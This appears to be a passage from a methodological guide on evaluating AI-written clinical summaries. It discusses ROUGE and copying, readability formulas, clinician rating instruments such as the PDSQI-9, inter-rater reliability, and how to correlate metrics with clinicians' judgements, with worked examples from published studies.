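Adams and colleagues recommend always reporting how strongly a metric correlates with copying. This is easy to do for ROUGE too, by calculating each summary's density and correlating the densities with the ROUGE scores. The study covered one program at one hospital, and sentences from the same summary are not independent, so the exact correlations could easily change.

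### Measuring faithfulness directly

The most direct method is to have clinicians mark each item against the notes, but six clinicians took about ten hours to cover 29 summaries this way. Shing and colleagues proposed a faster approximation that does not reward copying for its own sake. A program lists the medical terms in the notes, the reference and the candidate. Terms in both the notes and the reference count as useful, because the notes support them and a physician thought them worth including.

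Precision = C / S

Recall = C / T

Precision is C/S and recall is C/T, where S is the number of terms in the candidate, T is the number of useful terms, and C is the number of useful terms that the candidate contains. Suppose there are 10 useful terms, and a candidate has 12 terms, including 8 of the useful ones. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. The researchers combine the two in an F3 score, which gives recall three times the importance of precision and is 0.78 here. They also report the share of the candidate's terms that are in neither the notes nor the reference. If there is one such term, the share is 1/12, or 0.08.

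A program can't do well on these measures just by copying, since irrelevant terms from the notes lower its precision. Rewriting doesn't lower its score, provided the medical terms are still recognisable. However, a list of terms doesn't show how they relate to one another. The summary with the wrong catheter would score no lower for that error, because both catheters were in the notes.

### The penalised ROUGE used in Lausanne

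Another remedy is to adjust ROUGE itself. In their 2026 study, Xu and colleagues chose a penalised version of ROUGE partly because the alternative they considered, comparing overall meaning, could not penalise excessive length or direct copying. They asked each model for a summary of about 300 words.

| Model | Average length in words | ROUGE | Length penalty | Penalised ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
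| Falcon3 | 248 | 0.107 | 0.998 | 0.107 |
| Llama3.1 | 316 | 0.180 | 0.941 | 0.169 |
| Phi4 | 368 | 0.151 | 0.927 | 0.141 |
| Mistral-small | 391 | 0.184 | 0.833 | 0.156 |
| Meditron3 | 412 | 0.287 | 0.730 | 0.144 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | 445 | 0.190 | 0.727 | 0.114 |

The study multiplies the ROUGE score by a penalty that depends on the number of words in the summary. For Meditron3, multiplying its average score by its average penalty gives 0.21, but the published figure is 0.144. The researchers probably penalised each summary before averaging, and Meditron3's highest scores probably came from its longest summaries. If so, the penalty removed an advantage of length, which is relevant because the study's ROUGE measures recall, and recall can favour longer summaries.

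The length penalty does not address copying. A 250-word summary copied from the discharge letter would keep almost all of its score, while a clear 450-word rewrite would lose about a quarter. The reference text is not identified in the study. If it was the discharge letter, copied text would earn the highest possible recall for its length, and the penalty would not remove that advantage. No clinician rated these summaries, so it is unknown whether the penalised ranking is closer to what a doctor would find readable.

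An evaluator could add a penalty based on density, but it would also penalise appropriate copying. "Furosemide 40 mg twice daily" is a five-word copied fragment that should not be reworded, and the summaries news readers liked best consisted entirely of copied text. It is safer to report density and length in separate columns beside ROUGE, so that anyone comparing the systems can see whether the one with the highest score also copied the most.

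## Collecting clinicians' ratings of readability

Evaluators have to ask clinicians whether a summary is easy to read, because ROUGE, density and length come from counting words and cannot show this. The answers depend on how the question defines readability, which clinicians answer it and what they have already read about the patient.

### Readability and related qualities

Suppose a summary of a hospital stay reads: "74M HFrEF, ADHF 2/2 missed diuretics. IV furosemide, −6 kg. D/c on home dose." A cardiologist sees at once that a 74-year-old man with a weak heart became acutely unwell after missing his diuretics, lost 6 kg of fluid on intravenous furosemide and went home on his usual dose. A doctor from another specialty might have to look up half of it.

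The other is a smooth paragraph: "Mr Hall came to hospital after several difficult days at home. The team treated him promptly, and he felt steadily better. Physiotherapy helped him to manage the stairs, which his heart failure had made hard to climb, and he went home on Friday." It is easy to read, but it mentions the diagnosis, heart failure, only to explain why he found the stairs hard to climb.

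| Quality | Question for the rater | Terse note | Smooth paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | How easily can you read and follow it? | High for a cardiologist, low for others | High |
| Fluency | Are the sentences grammatical and natural? | Low | High |
| Coherence | Do the sentences follow from one another? | High | High |
| Conciseness | Does it avoid unnecessary words and detail? | High | Low |
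| Completeness | Does it include everything important? | Fairly high | Low |
| Usefulness | Would it help you to treat this patient? | High for a cardiologist | Low |

These marks are illustrative, and raters could reasonably dispute some of them. A doctor who had to search for the diagnosis might mark the smooth paragraph down for readability, while another might see the problem as one of content. The instructions should settle this, for example by including a separate question about how quickly the reader can find the main diagnosis.

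*Readability Controllable Biomedical Document Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2022) found a clear gap between readability and fluency. The study used research papers whose authors had written both a technical and a plain-language summary. Evaluators gave the technical summaries 4.83 out of 5 for grammar and 4.62 for coherence. Experts rated their readability at 4.90, but laypeople rated it at 3.37.

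Researchers don't agree on a definition either. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) describe three. Some researchers mean only the difficulty of the words and sentences, others include the text's coherence, and others also include its information content. Belem and colleagues examined the reasons people had given for judging 90 explanations suitable for elementary school, high school or graduate readers. Vocabulary was the most common reason, but people also mentioned examples, depth of detail and whether the topic belonged to a particular stage of education.

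### Why formulas cannot replace readers

A readability formula needs no raters, which makes it a tempting substitute. Flesch-Kincaid, for example, gives a US school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The note "Hx of SOB. CXR clear. Home on abx." has eight words in three sentences. If the program counts each abbreviation as one syllable, its Flesch-Kincaid grade is −2.75, below any real school grade. Spelled out as "History of shortness of breath. Chest X-ray clear. Home on antibiotics", the note has 11 words and 19 syllables, and the grade rises to 6.2. The formula therefore rates the abbreviated note as far easier, though most people can't read it.

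Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with readers' ratings of 60 plain-language summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular formula in this field, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, had the highest correlation, at 0.37. Readers gave one summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome 4.05 out of 5, probably in part because it explained that this is "a very serious lung disease", but Flesch-Kincaid put it at college level (13.9). The formula gave an easier grade of 10.0 to an abstract about measuring a bile acid in patients with jaundice, partly because the abstract used short, poorly explained abbreviations such as GCDC and SPE.

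Cachola and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to clinical notes. But these notes contain even more abbreviations, so the formula's rating of short words as easier to read is likely to be at least as misleading there.

Readability formulas can also rate the simpler text as harder. Luo and colleagues applied Flesch-Kincaid to abstracts of Cochrane medical reviews and to their plain-language versions. The abstracts averaged grade 11.8 and the plain-language versions 12.7, where a higher grade means harder text.

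Two readability formulas can disagree about which texts are easier to read. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared human simplifications of biomedical text with those of two language models, Mistral and QWen. The human versions scored grade 9.4 on Dale-Chall and the models' about 12.3, but on Flesch-Kincaid the human versions scored 12.7 and the models' 11.8 and 11.5. In Belem and colleagues' test of 897 explanations by GPT-4, word count followed readers' judgements of reading level more closely (0.46) than any of eight formulas did (0.24 to 0.39).

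Readability formulas and human raters sometimes agree. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025), GPT-4o simplified 20 cardiology discharge summaries for patients, using two kinds of prompt. Three formulas showed a clear improvement, and medical experts agreed that patients could understand the results in 88% of ratings for one prompt and 97% for the other. A formula can evidently detect a large, deliberate simplification. But two summaries written for doctors usually differ much less, and doctors may not want simpler words.

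### How the rating scales word the question

Sotudeh, Goharian and Filice (2020), in *Attend to Medical Ontologies*, tested a program that writes radiology impressions with a type of neural network that large language models have since replaced. They sorted its impressions by ROUGE-1 and sampled 100 across the whole range, which is a good way to avoid testing only high-scoring summaries. Two radiologists and a medical student then scored these and the human-written impressions, shuffled together, from 1 to 3 for readability, accuracy and completeness.

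The biomedical question-answering contest BioASQ rates readability on a five-point scale. Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues (2015), in *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*, describe how experts scored its first round in 2013. The answers were short summaries of research articles rather than of patients' notes. Lindo, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Natural Language Processing Model for Radiology Reports*, also used a five-point scale to rate radiology impressions in English, Portuguese and German.

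The most detailed instrument is the nine-item PDSQI-9. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapted it from the PDQI-9, a 2012 instrument for rating clinicians' notes, to rate summaries written by language models. The item closest to readability is "Comprehensible".

| Source | What the raters read | Wording of the item | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
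| Sotudeh and colleagues | Radiology impressions | "understandable or nonsense" | 1–3 |
| Tsatsaronis and colleagues | Answers from research articles | "easily readable and fluent" | 1–5 |
| Lindo and colleagues | Radiology impressions | Readability, from very poor to very good | 1–5 |
| PDSQI-9 | Summaries of several clinical notes | "clear, without ambiguity or sections that are difficult to understand" | 1–5, with each point described |

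If the worst score means "nonsense", a clumsy but intelligible impression can easily get full marks. In 73% of Sotudeh and colleagues' comparisons, the program's impression and the radiologist's both scored 3 for readability. Some of these impressions were probably easier to read than others, but the scale was too coarse to record the difference.

The BioASQ wording covers two qualities at once, so a rater has no clear way to score the terse cardiology note. The contest also averages readability with three other scores, for necessary information, irrelevant information and repetition. The best system in the second batch averaged 4.23, and Tsatsaronis and colleagues call some answers in that batch "highly readable". The average can't show that the answers were readable, because high scores for content could have produced it.

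### Copying and the PDSQI-9

The other PDSQI-9 items cover citations, accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organisation, succinctness, synthesis of the facts and stigmatising language. Three of the nine items concern how a summary reads, and the table paraphrases the definitions of their lowest, middle and highest scores.

| Item | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | Overly complex wording and terms unfamiliar to the intended reader | Source wording unchanged, including complex terms that could have been simpler | Plain, well-structured language, completely familiar to the intended reader |
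| Organized | Facts out of order and grouped incoherently | Same order or grouping as the source | Logical order and logical grouping |
| Succinct | Too wordy throughout, with repetition | At least one statement repeats content, or several are wordy | Fewest possible words, with no repetition |

An extractive summary that keeps the source's complex terms and order gets 3 on the first two items, even if the specialist reading it has no difficulty. Copied wording often raises ROUGE scores, but these items can penalise it. If ROUGE and Comprehensible scores moved in opposite directions, part of the reason could be the scoring rules rather than the readers' experience. An evaluator can check this by adding a simple question about ease of reading that doesn't mention the source.

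A shortened PDQI-9 may be enough for short notes. *Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality* (2025) reduced it to five items (clear, complete, concise, relevant and organized), each scored on a three-point scale. Raters still score clarity, brevity and organisation separately, but three points make it hard to distinguish good notes from very good ones.

### How the researchers tested the PDSQI-9

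The notes came from 200 patients at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics, with three to five notes per patient. GPT-4o wrote 100 of the summaries, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote 50 each. To get summaries of widely varying quality, the researchers prompted the smaller models to make mistakes, such as inventing or omitting facts, and gave GPT-4o a random mixture of good and bad instructions.

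Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations. Five were one to five years past graduation, and the other two had at least ten years' experience. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on the 48 summaries used for the comparison. The instrument as a whole clearly separated GPT-4o's best summaries from the smaller models' deliberately poor ones.

The researchers also looked for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together. Organized and Succinct were grouped with Cited and Useful, while Comprehensible was largely separate from the other items. This supports rating readability separately, since a total score would mostly reflect other qualities.

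### Choosing the raters

The raters should resemble the people who will use the summaries. Referring doctors are the main readers of radiology impressions, but radiologists often rate them, as in the studies by Sotudeh and by Lindo. A radiologist may find "cardiomediastinal silhouette" clear when a referring doctor does not. When Xu and colleagues tested patient-friendly discharge notes in Lausanne, two clinicians, rather than patients, rated the notes. For a discharge summary, the panel could include a specialist, a hospital doctor from another department and a general practitioner, with separate results for each.

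Training helps raters interpret the scale in the same way. For the PDSQI-9, three senior physicians scored three example cases, which the trainers used in a live session. The raters then practised, discussed their disagreements and scored three more cases before starting on the full set. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, gave their eight clinicians only written instructions. For readability, the training cases should include a terse specialist note and a smooth but vague paragraph, because raters are most likely to interpret the question differently for these.

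### Blinding, pairs and order

Mehri and colleagues compared 292 discharge summaries written by physicians at a Dutch hospital with GPT-4o's versions for the same patients. Two clinicians rated each pair in random order, without knowing which summary was GPT-4o's. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5 but did not rate readability. The definition of conciseness included "clarity", so GPT-4o's higher median for conciseness (5.0 against 4.5) could mean that its summaries were clearer, shorter or both.

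Even when the author's name is hidden, raters may be able to tell from the style whether a human or an AI wrote a summary. *Open-Source Tool for Evaluating Human-Generated vs. AI-Generated Medical Notes* (2025) describes a rating tool in which raters also record whether they think a human or an AI wrote each note, or that they can't tell. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists read four answers to each clinical question, one from a human expert and three from language models, and tried to pick out the human one. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. If raters do much better than that, their opinion of AI may have influenced their scores. An evaluator can reduce the clues by giving every summary the same headings, font and list style, unless the study is also testing layout.

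Comparing summaries in pairs can reveal a difference between two that would both get 5 if rated separately, but the question has to be about readability. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare one-sentence summaries of 99 visits for accuracy, completeness, clinical utility and overall preference. A physician could prefer a summary because it mentioned an important drug, even if the other one was easier to read. Asking "Which was easier to follow?" would avoid this.

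Pairs also create an order effect. Someone who has just read one account of a patient's stay will follow the second more easily, even if it is badly written. Random order spreads this advantage evenly between the systems but adds noise. Researchers can avoid this by giving each rater only one version of each patient's summary and balancing the versions across raters, but they then need more raters or more patients. Giving each rater the summaries in a different order also keeps tiredness from always affecting the same ones.

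### Source notes and the number of summaries

Raters need the source notes to judge accuracy and completeness, but the notes interfere with judging readability. A doctor who has just read them already knows what "this" or "he" refers to in a copied sentence. The evaluator can collect the readability score first, then reveal the notes and ask about content. The evaluator can also time how long clinicians take to correct a draft, but this measures errors as well as readability.

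Reading the notes also takes up much of the time. In the PDSQI-9 study, the less experienced physicians took a median of 10.9 minutes per evaluation, including reading the notes. The notes had a median length of nearly 3,000 words, compared with about 330 for the summaries. At that pace, three physicians rating the same 100 summaries would need about 55 hours in total. A separate readability study without the notes could cover many more summaries in the same time.

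Studies have used very different numbers of summaries. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) had one clinical expert judge completeness, correctness and conciseness for three admissions, and describes the result as preliminary. Lindo and colleagues used 30 examples. Their English-only and multilingual models had the same readability score (4.73), but the share of English impressions at least as good as the human version rose from 67% to 80%, a difference of only four impressions.

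The PDSQI-9 researchers calculated that each of five raters needed to complete at least 84 evaluations to give a reasonably precise measure of agreement. The calculation assumed that scores would spread evenly from 1 to 5. Scores for "Comprehensible" did not, so a study of readability may need more summaries or a wider range of quality.

### Measuring agreement between raters

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares the differences between summaries with the raters' disagreements about each one. The PDSQI-9 study used a version called ICC(3,k):

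ICC(3,k) = (B − E) / B

B measures how much the summaries' average scores vary. E measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for some raters being stricter than others. The number of raters is k, and the result is the reliability of their average score.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D / C

D is the average disagreement between scores for the same summary, and C is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

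If one physician rates three summaries 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2, ICC(3,k) is 1 because the second physician is stricter by the same amount each time. Krippendorff's alpha is lower because this difference counts as disagreement. Using squared differences, the observed disagreement (D) is 1 and the disagreement expected by chance (C) is 2.2, so alpha, which is 1 − D/C, is 0.55.

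Published ICCs and alphas also differ because ICC(3,k) measures the reliability of the average of several raters' scores. If the average of k raters has reliability R, one rater has reliability r = R / (k − (k − 1)R). The last column applies this formula to the PDSQI-9 results for five raters.

| PDSQI-9 item | ICC, average of five raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Estimated ICC, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
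| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.663 | 0.67 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.400 | 0.43 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.17 |
| Whole instrument | 0.867 | 0.575 | 0.57 |

We can therefore learn little about readability from the headline figure of 0.867. To reach a reliability of 0.8 on similar summaries, an evaluator would need to average scores from about two physicians for Succinct, but about 20 for Comprehensible. Because of random disagreement, even a metric that tracked readability perfectly would be expected to correlate at only about 0.41 (the square root of 0.17) with one physician's Comprehensible scores.

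### Disagreements about style

Clinicians' ratings differ partly because they want different things from a summary. Some may prefer a list of problems to a narrative in date order, or be tired by abbreviations that their colleagues read quickly. Training can get raters to agree on what a score of 4 means, but it won't make them find the same text equally easy to read.

For one PDSQI-9 item, physicians judged whether the notes offered a chance to combine separate facts into a broader conclusion, such as turning a high blood-sugar result and missed diet advice into "poorly controlled diabetes". They were unanimous on only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Combining facts in this way is much of the difference between extractive and abstractive summaries, so an average score could hide a split between raters who prefer copied facts and those who prefer a synthesis. Reporting each rater's scores and asking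 raters for a short reason would reveal such a split.

### When nearly every summary scores 5

Agreement coefficients can also be low because the scores hardly vary. Suppose two physicians each rate ten summaries, giving nine of them a 5 and one a 4, but they give the 4 to different summaries. They agree on eight of the ten, yet alpha is −0.06, because two lists made up almost entirely of 5s would match about as often by chance.

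This probably explains much of the low figure for Comprehensible. Its median was 5, and no summary scored 1, even though the researchers had tried to produce bad ones. They attribute this to the difficulty of getting the models to write incomprehensible text. Models have since improved, so the problem is probably worse now. Lindo and colleagues found a similar ceiling, with average readability between 4.33 and 4.90 for every model and language.

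Mehri and colleagues reported a Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that is less affected by bunched scores, of 0.88 for the conciseness of GPT-4o's summaries. The clinicians therefore usually gave similar marks, but since most of the marks were close to 5, this agreement doesn't show that they could reliably tell a better summary from a worse one.

ROUGE can correlate with readability ratings only if the ratings vary. If every summary scores 5, the correlation is undefined, and if only a few score 4, those few determine the result. A small pilot would reveal the problem before clinicians spend many hours on the full study. The evaluator could then ask clinicians to compare pairs of summaries, use a finer scale, or add summaries that are likely to read badly, such as extracts from scattered notes or versions with shuffled sentences. The evaluator should report results for these added summaries separately,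 because deliberately bad summaries make raters seem more consistent than they would be when choosing between two good systems.

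## Calculating agreement between ROUGE and clinicians

Once clinicians have rated a set of summaries, an evaluator can calculate how closely ROUGE follows their ratings, usually as a correlation between −1 and 1, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The same scores and ratings can give very different correlations, depending on the formula, whether the evaluator averages the scores first, and which systems the comparison includes.

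### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how close the points on a graph of ratings against ROUGE scores lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a ROUGE score, y is the matching rating, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A single extreme point can change r greatly.

Spearman's ρ (rho) depends only on the order of the scores. If there are no ties, the formula is:

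ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The number of items is n, and d is the difference between an item's rank on ROUGE and its rank in the ratings.

Kendall's τ (tau) compares the items two at a time:

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

P is the number of pairs that ROUGE and the clinicians put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. Readability ratings often tie, so many researchers use a version of Kendall's τ called τ-b. It replaces the denominator with √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where T is the number of pairs that tie only on ROUGE and U is the number that tie only in the ratings.

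Suppose ROUGE ranks four systems A, B, C, D and the clinicians rank them A, C, B, D. The ranks of B and C each differ by one, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Five of the six pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ is usually lower than ρ, so a τ from one paper and a ρ from another are not directly comparable.

### System-level and summary-level agreement

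For system-level agreement, the evaluator averages each system's ROUGE scores and clinicians' ratings over all patients, then correlates the averages. For summary-level agreement, the evaluator correlates the scores and ratings of the systems' summaries for each patient separately, then averages the correlations. In this invented example, three systems summarise a long hospital stay and a short one.

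| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, ROUGE-1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Long stay, readability | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Short stay, ROUGE-1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Short stay, readability | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Average ROUGE-1 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Average readability | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The averages are in the same order and equally spaced, so the system-level correlation is 1. The correlation is also 1 for the long stay alone but −1 for the short stay, which makes the summary-level correlation 0. The system-level correlation is high because the systems differed much more on the long stay, so the differences between their averages come mostly from that stay.

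*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) recommends choosing the level of agreement by the decision the metric has to support. A hospital deciding which system to buy needs system-level agreement, while a program that drafts several summaries of one stay and shows the doctor the best one needs summary-level agreement. In the example, selecting by ROUGE would give the right system to buy but the least readable draft for the short stay.

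Papers also use the same name for different calculations. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the patient-by-patient version "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a single correlation over all the summaries pooled, which would be 0.85 in the example. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compares 12 measures, combining the three coefficients with four ways of grouping the scores. When reading a published correlation, it helps to check the formula as well as the name.

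Real data show a similar gap between the levels. In *References Matter*, system-level correlations with ratings of news summaries were generally higher than those for individual summaries, although many were still weak or moderate with only a few references. The ratings covered coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article, and the systems dated from 2017 to 2019. The study reports no system-level correlation for current language models because it had only four to rank.

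### A test on Finnish cardiac notes

Moen, Heimonen and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation of Automatically Generated Clinical Discharge Summaries*, measured system-level agreement using the notes of heart patients at a Finnish university hospital. They tested seven extractive methods, including a random baseline and an oracle that chose sentences to maximise ROUGE-2. The physician's discharge summary was the reference and set the length limit for every extract. The extracted sentences stayed in the order in which clinicians had written them.

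Three experts rated the seven extracts and the physician's original for five hospital stays, without knowing which was which. They used 30 items from the region's guideline on what a discharge summary should contain, such as the reason for admission, home medication and follow-up instructions. An item scored 0 if it was missing, 1 if partly included and 2 if fully included, and the experts could also mark it as not relevant. The ratings therefore measure content rather than readability.

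The researchers averaged the experts' scores and divided the result by the original's score. The ROUGE scores are averages over 156 stays, including the five the experts rated.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | Experts' content score | ROUGE-2 rank | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle | 0.71 | 0.66 | 2 | 3 |
| Method 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| Method 5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 4 | 4 |
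| Method 1 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 5 | 6 |
| Method 4 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 6 | 8 |
| Random | 0.21 | 0.52 | 7 | 7 |
| Method 3 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 8 | 5 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 16, so ρ is 1 − 96/504, or 0.81. But three of the eight entries are not systems a hospital would choose between. The original has a perfect ROUGE score because it is the reference, the oracle needs the reference to work, and the random baseline is there only for comparison. Without these three, the squared differences add up to 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70.

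With five systems, a ρ of 0.70 could easily arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five systems, 14 agree with the experts' order at least this well, so an unrelated ranking would do so about 12% of the time. With three systems, an unrelated ranking would match perfectly one time in six. A hospital with three candidate programs therefore can't learn much from system-level agreement, however many summaries its clinicians rate.

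| Entries compared | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Five real methods | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Pearson's r stays at 0.94 because Methods 2 and 5 are well ahead of the other three on both measures. This agreement is the study's best evidence for ROUGE. The experts scored these two methods and the oracle significantly higher than the other four extracts, and ROUGE separated the same two groups. ROUGE was little use for ranking the extracts within the lower group. Method 3 had the lowest ROUGE-2 score overall but the highest content score in that group, although the differences within the group were too small to mean much.

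Small differences in scores can also affect the choice of metric. Moen and colleagues found the best agreement with ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words and pairs of words with up to a few others between them. Its ρ was 0.86 instead of 0.81. The whole improvement came from Method 3 and the random baseline swapping ranks, with ROUGE-SU4 scores of 0.2013 and 0.2001.

### The oracle's advantage

The oracle scored well above the best real method, Method 2, on ROUGE-2 (0.71 against 0.59), but slightly below it in the experts' ratings (0.66 against 0.67). A gap of 0.01 over five stays is too small to show that the experts preferred Method 2. Still, the oracle's large lead on ROUGE-2 came with no visible gain in the experts' ratings, even though they were rating content and not style.

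Some of the bigrams the oracle matched probably had little to do with the 30 items, so its ROUGE score does not show how good an extract can be.

The experts' scores were also closer together than the ROUGE scores. Randomly chosen sentences got 52% of the original's content score but only 21% of its ROUGE-2 score. Moen and colleagues partly attribute this to the small sample and the rating scheme. Several items, such as the dates of the stay and who referred the patient, were already in structured fields of the record and did not need to be in the notes. The experts covered only five stays because they found the work very slow and difficult. Moen and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they can't be generalised.

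### The 2016 follow-up

In *Comparison of automatic summarisation methods for clinical free text notes*, Moen, Peltonen and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with new extractive methods and found a Spearman correlation above 0.90. Agreement between raters, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.74, compared with 0.68 in 2014. The researchers concluded that ROUGE could replace human evaluation during development, when having experts rate every version would be impractical.

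Moen (2016) explains in the doctoral thesis *Distributional Semantic Models for Clinical Text Applied to Health Record Summarization*, which includes both studies, that the second used a somewhat simplified rating scheme so that the experts could cover more summaries. Moen describes the scheme without mentioning a question about readability. Because the scheme simplified a content checklist, it most likely rated content too.

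The eight methods again included an oracle and a random baseline, which can raise a rank correlation on their own. Suppose the two rankings of the eight methods correlate at 0.905, with the oracle first and the random baseline last in both. The rankings of the other six would then correlate at only 0.77. The best ROUGE variants also changed, from ROUGE-SU4 in 2014 to ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L in 2016.

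Both studies tested only extractive methods, so differences in ROUGE mostly reflected which sentences each method chose, which a content checklist also measures. They therefore support using ROUGE to compare the content of summaries from different extractive methods, but they don't test whether ROUGE can compare extractive summaries with abstractive ones or whether it tracks readability.

### How unreliable ratings limit the correlation

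A low correlation may be the fault of the ratings rather than of ROUGE. Suppose each rating is the summary's true readability plus a random error. If V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors, the reliability of the ratings is:

R = V / (V + E)

Even a metric that matched the true values exactly would have a correlation with the ratings of only V / √(V(V + E)) = √R, where V is the variance of the true values, E is the variance of the rating errors, and R is V / (V + E). If the two variances are equal, R is 0.5 and the correlation is about 0.71.

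A reliability of 0.50 is realistic for readability. It is the reliability of the average of five physicians' scores for "Comprehensible" in the PDSQI-9 study described in the previous section. If ROUGE correlated at 0.35 with such scores, its estimated correlation with true readability would be 0.35 divided by the square root of 0.50 (0.71), or 0.49. That is still modest, but a reader who assumed the observed correlation could reach 1, rather than 0.71, would judge ROUGE too harshly.

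ROUGE scores also vary with the choice of reference summary, and this error lowers the correlation further. If the reliability were 0.5 for the clinicians' ratings and 0.6 for ROUGE, the correlation could be at most √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55.

The reliability used to calculate the limit on a correlation has to describe the same scores as the correlation. In the 2014 Finnish study, a reliability of 0.68 would give a limit of 0.82, but the published Pearson correlation was 0.94. The correlation could exceed this limit because it used averages over five stays and three experts, which contain less random error than the ratings of individual summaries that the 0.68 describes. The 95% confidence interval for the reliability was 0.25 to 0.85, so the limit for individual summaries could be from 0.50 to 0.92.

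Averaging over more patients raises the limit on system-level agreement, provided the systems differ in readability. If they are almost equally readable, V is close to zero and even a small error can change their ranking.

### Systems with similar scores

Researchers usually need ROUGE to choose between systems with similar scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed 23 papers that proposed news summarisers. The average improvement over the next-best system was 0.49 ROUGE-1 points on a scale of 0 to 100, or about 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1.

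They then calculated Kendall's τ-b between ROUGE-1 and human ratings on two collections of news summaries. SummEval covers 16 systems, with summaries rated for relevance, and REALSumm covers 25, with summaries scored for how much important content they contain. Neither set of ratings measures readability, and all the systems are older than today's language models.

| System pairs compared | SummEval | REALSumm |
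|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs within 0.5 points on ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE and the raters agreed on the order of 54% of the pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The moderate agreement over all pairs came mostly from pairs of systems 5 to 10 points apart, which ROUGE ranked correctly. The Finnish results show the same pattern, with good agreement on which methods were much better and little on the order of the rest.

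The evidence for close pairs is limited. They make up about 20% of the 120 possible pairs on SummEval, so the τ of 0.08 means that roughly 13 pairs were in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. The human rankings were also unstable. When the researchers ranked the systems by human ratings on two random samples of 100 articles, the average τ between the two rankings was at most about 0.85. Deutsch and colleagues accept that these problems prevent a definite conclusion and call the figures their best estimates. Dai and colleagues report that two studies from 2023 also found similar systems much harder to tell apart than very different ones.

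The 0.5-point threshold comes from news and may not suit hospital notes, but many clinical comparisons involve gaps of this size. On the chest X-ray reports in the first section, the new extractive model beat the first-three-sentences baseline by 0.0013 (0.13 points) on ROUGE-1. That is about a quarter of the threshold, so we shouldn't expect clinicians to notice the difference.

A confidence interval shows how much a correlation depends on which patients are in the sample. To calculate one, the evaluator draws patients at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to very good agreement.

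Deutsch and colleagues narrowed these intervals by calculating ROUGE on all 11,490 test articles instead of only the 100 with human ratings. The intervals shrank by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. A hospital can do the same without more work from clinicians, but this can't make up for having ratings from only a few patients. The Finnish study calculated ROUGE on 156 stays, but its experts' judgements came from only five.

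### Readability and content together

ROUGE may correlate with readability ratings only because the more readable summaries also have better content. If one system writes complete, clear summaries and another writes unclear, incomplete ones, ROUGE can separate them by content alone, and it will appear to measure readability.

A metric can correlate with ratings of one quality by measuring another, because ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together. Dai and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ernst and others that showed this problem on SummEval. Metrics that compare a summary with a reference correlated well with fluency ratings, but they failed to detect the damage when the researchers put every verb into its dictionary form, turning "was treated" into something like "be treat".

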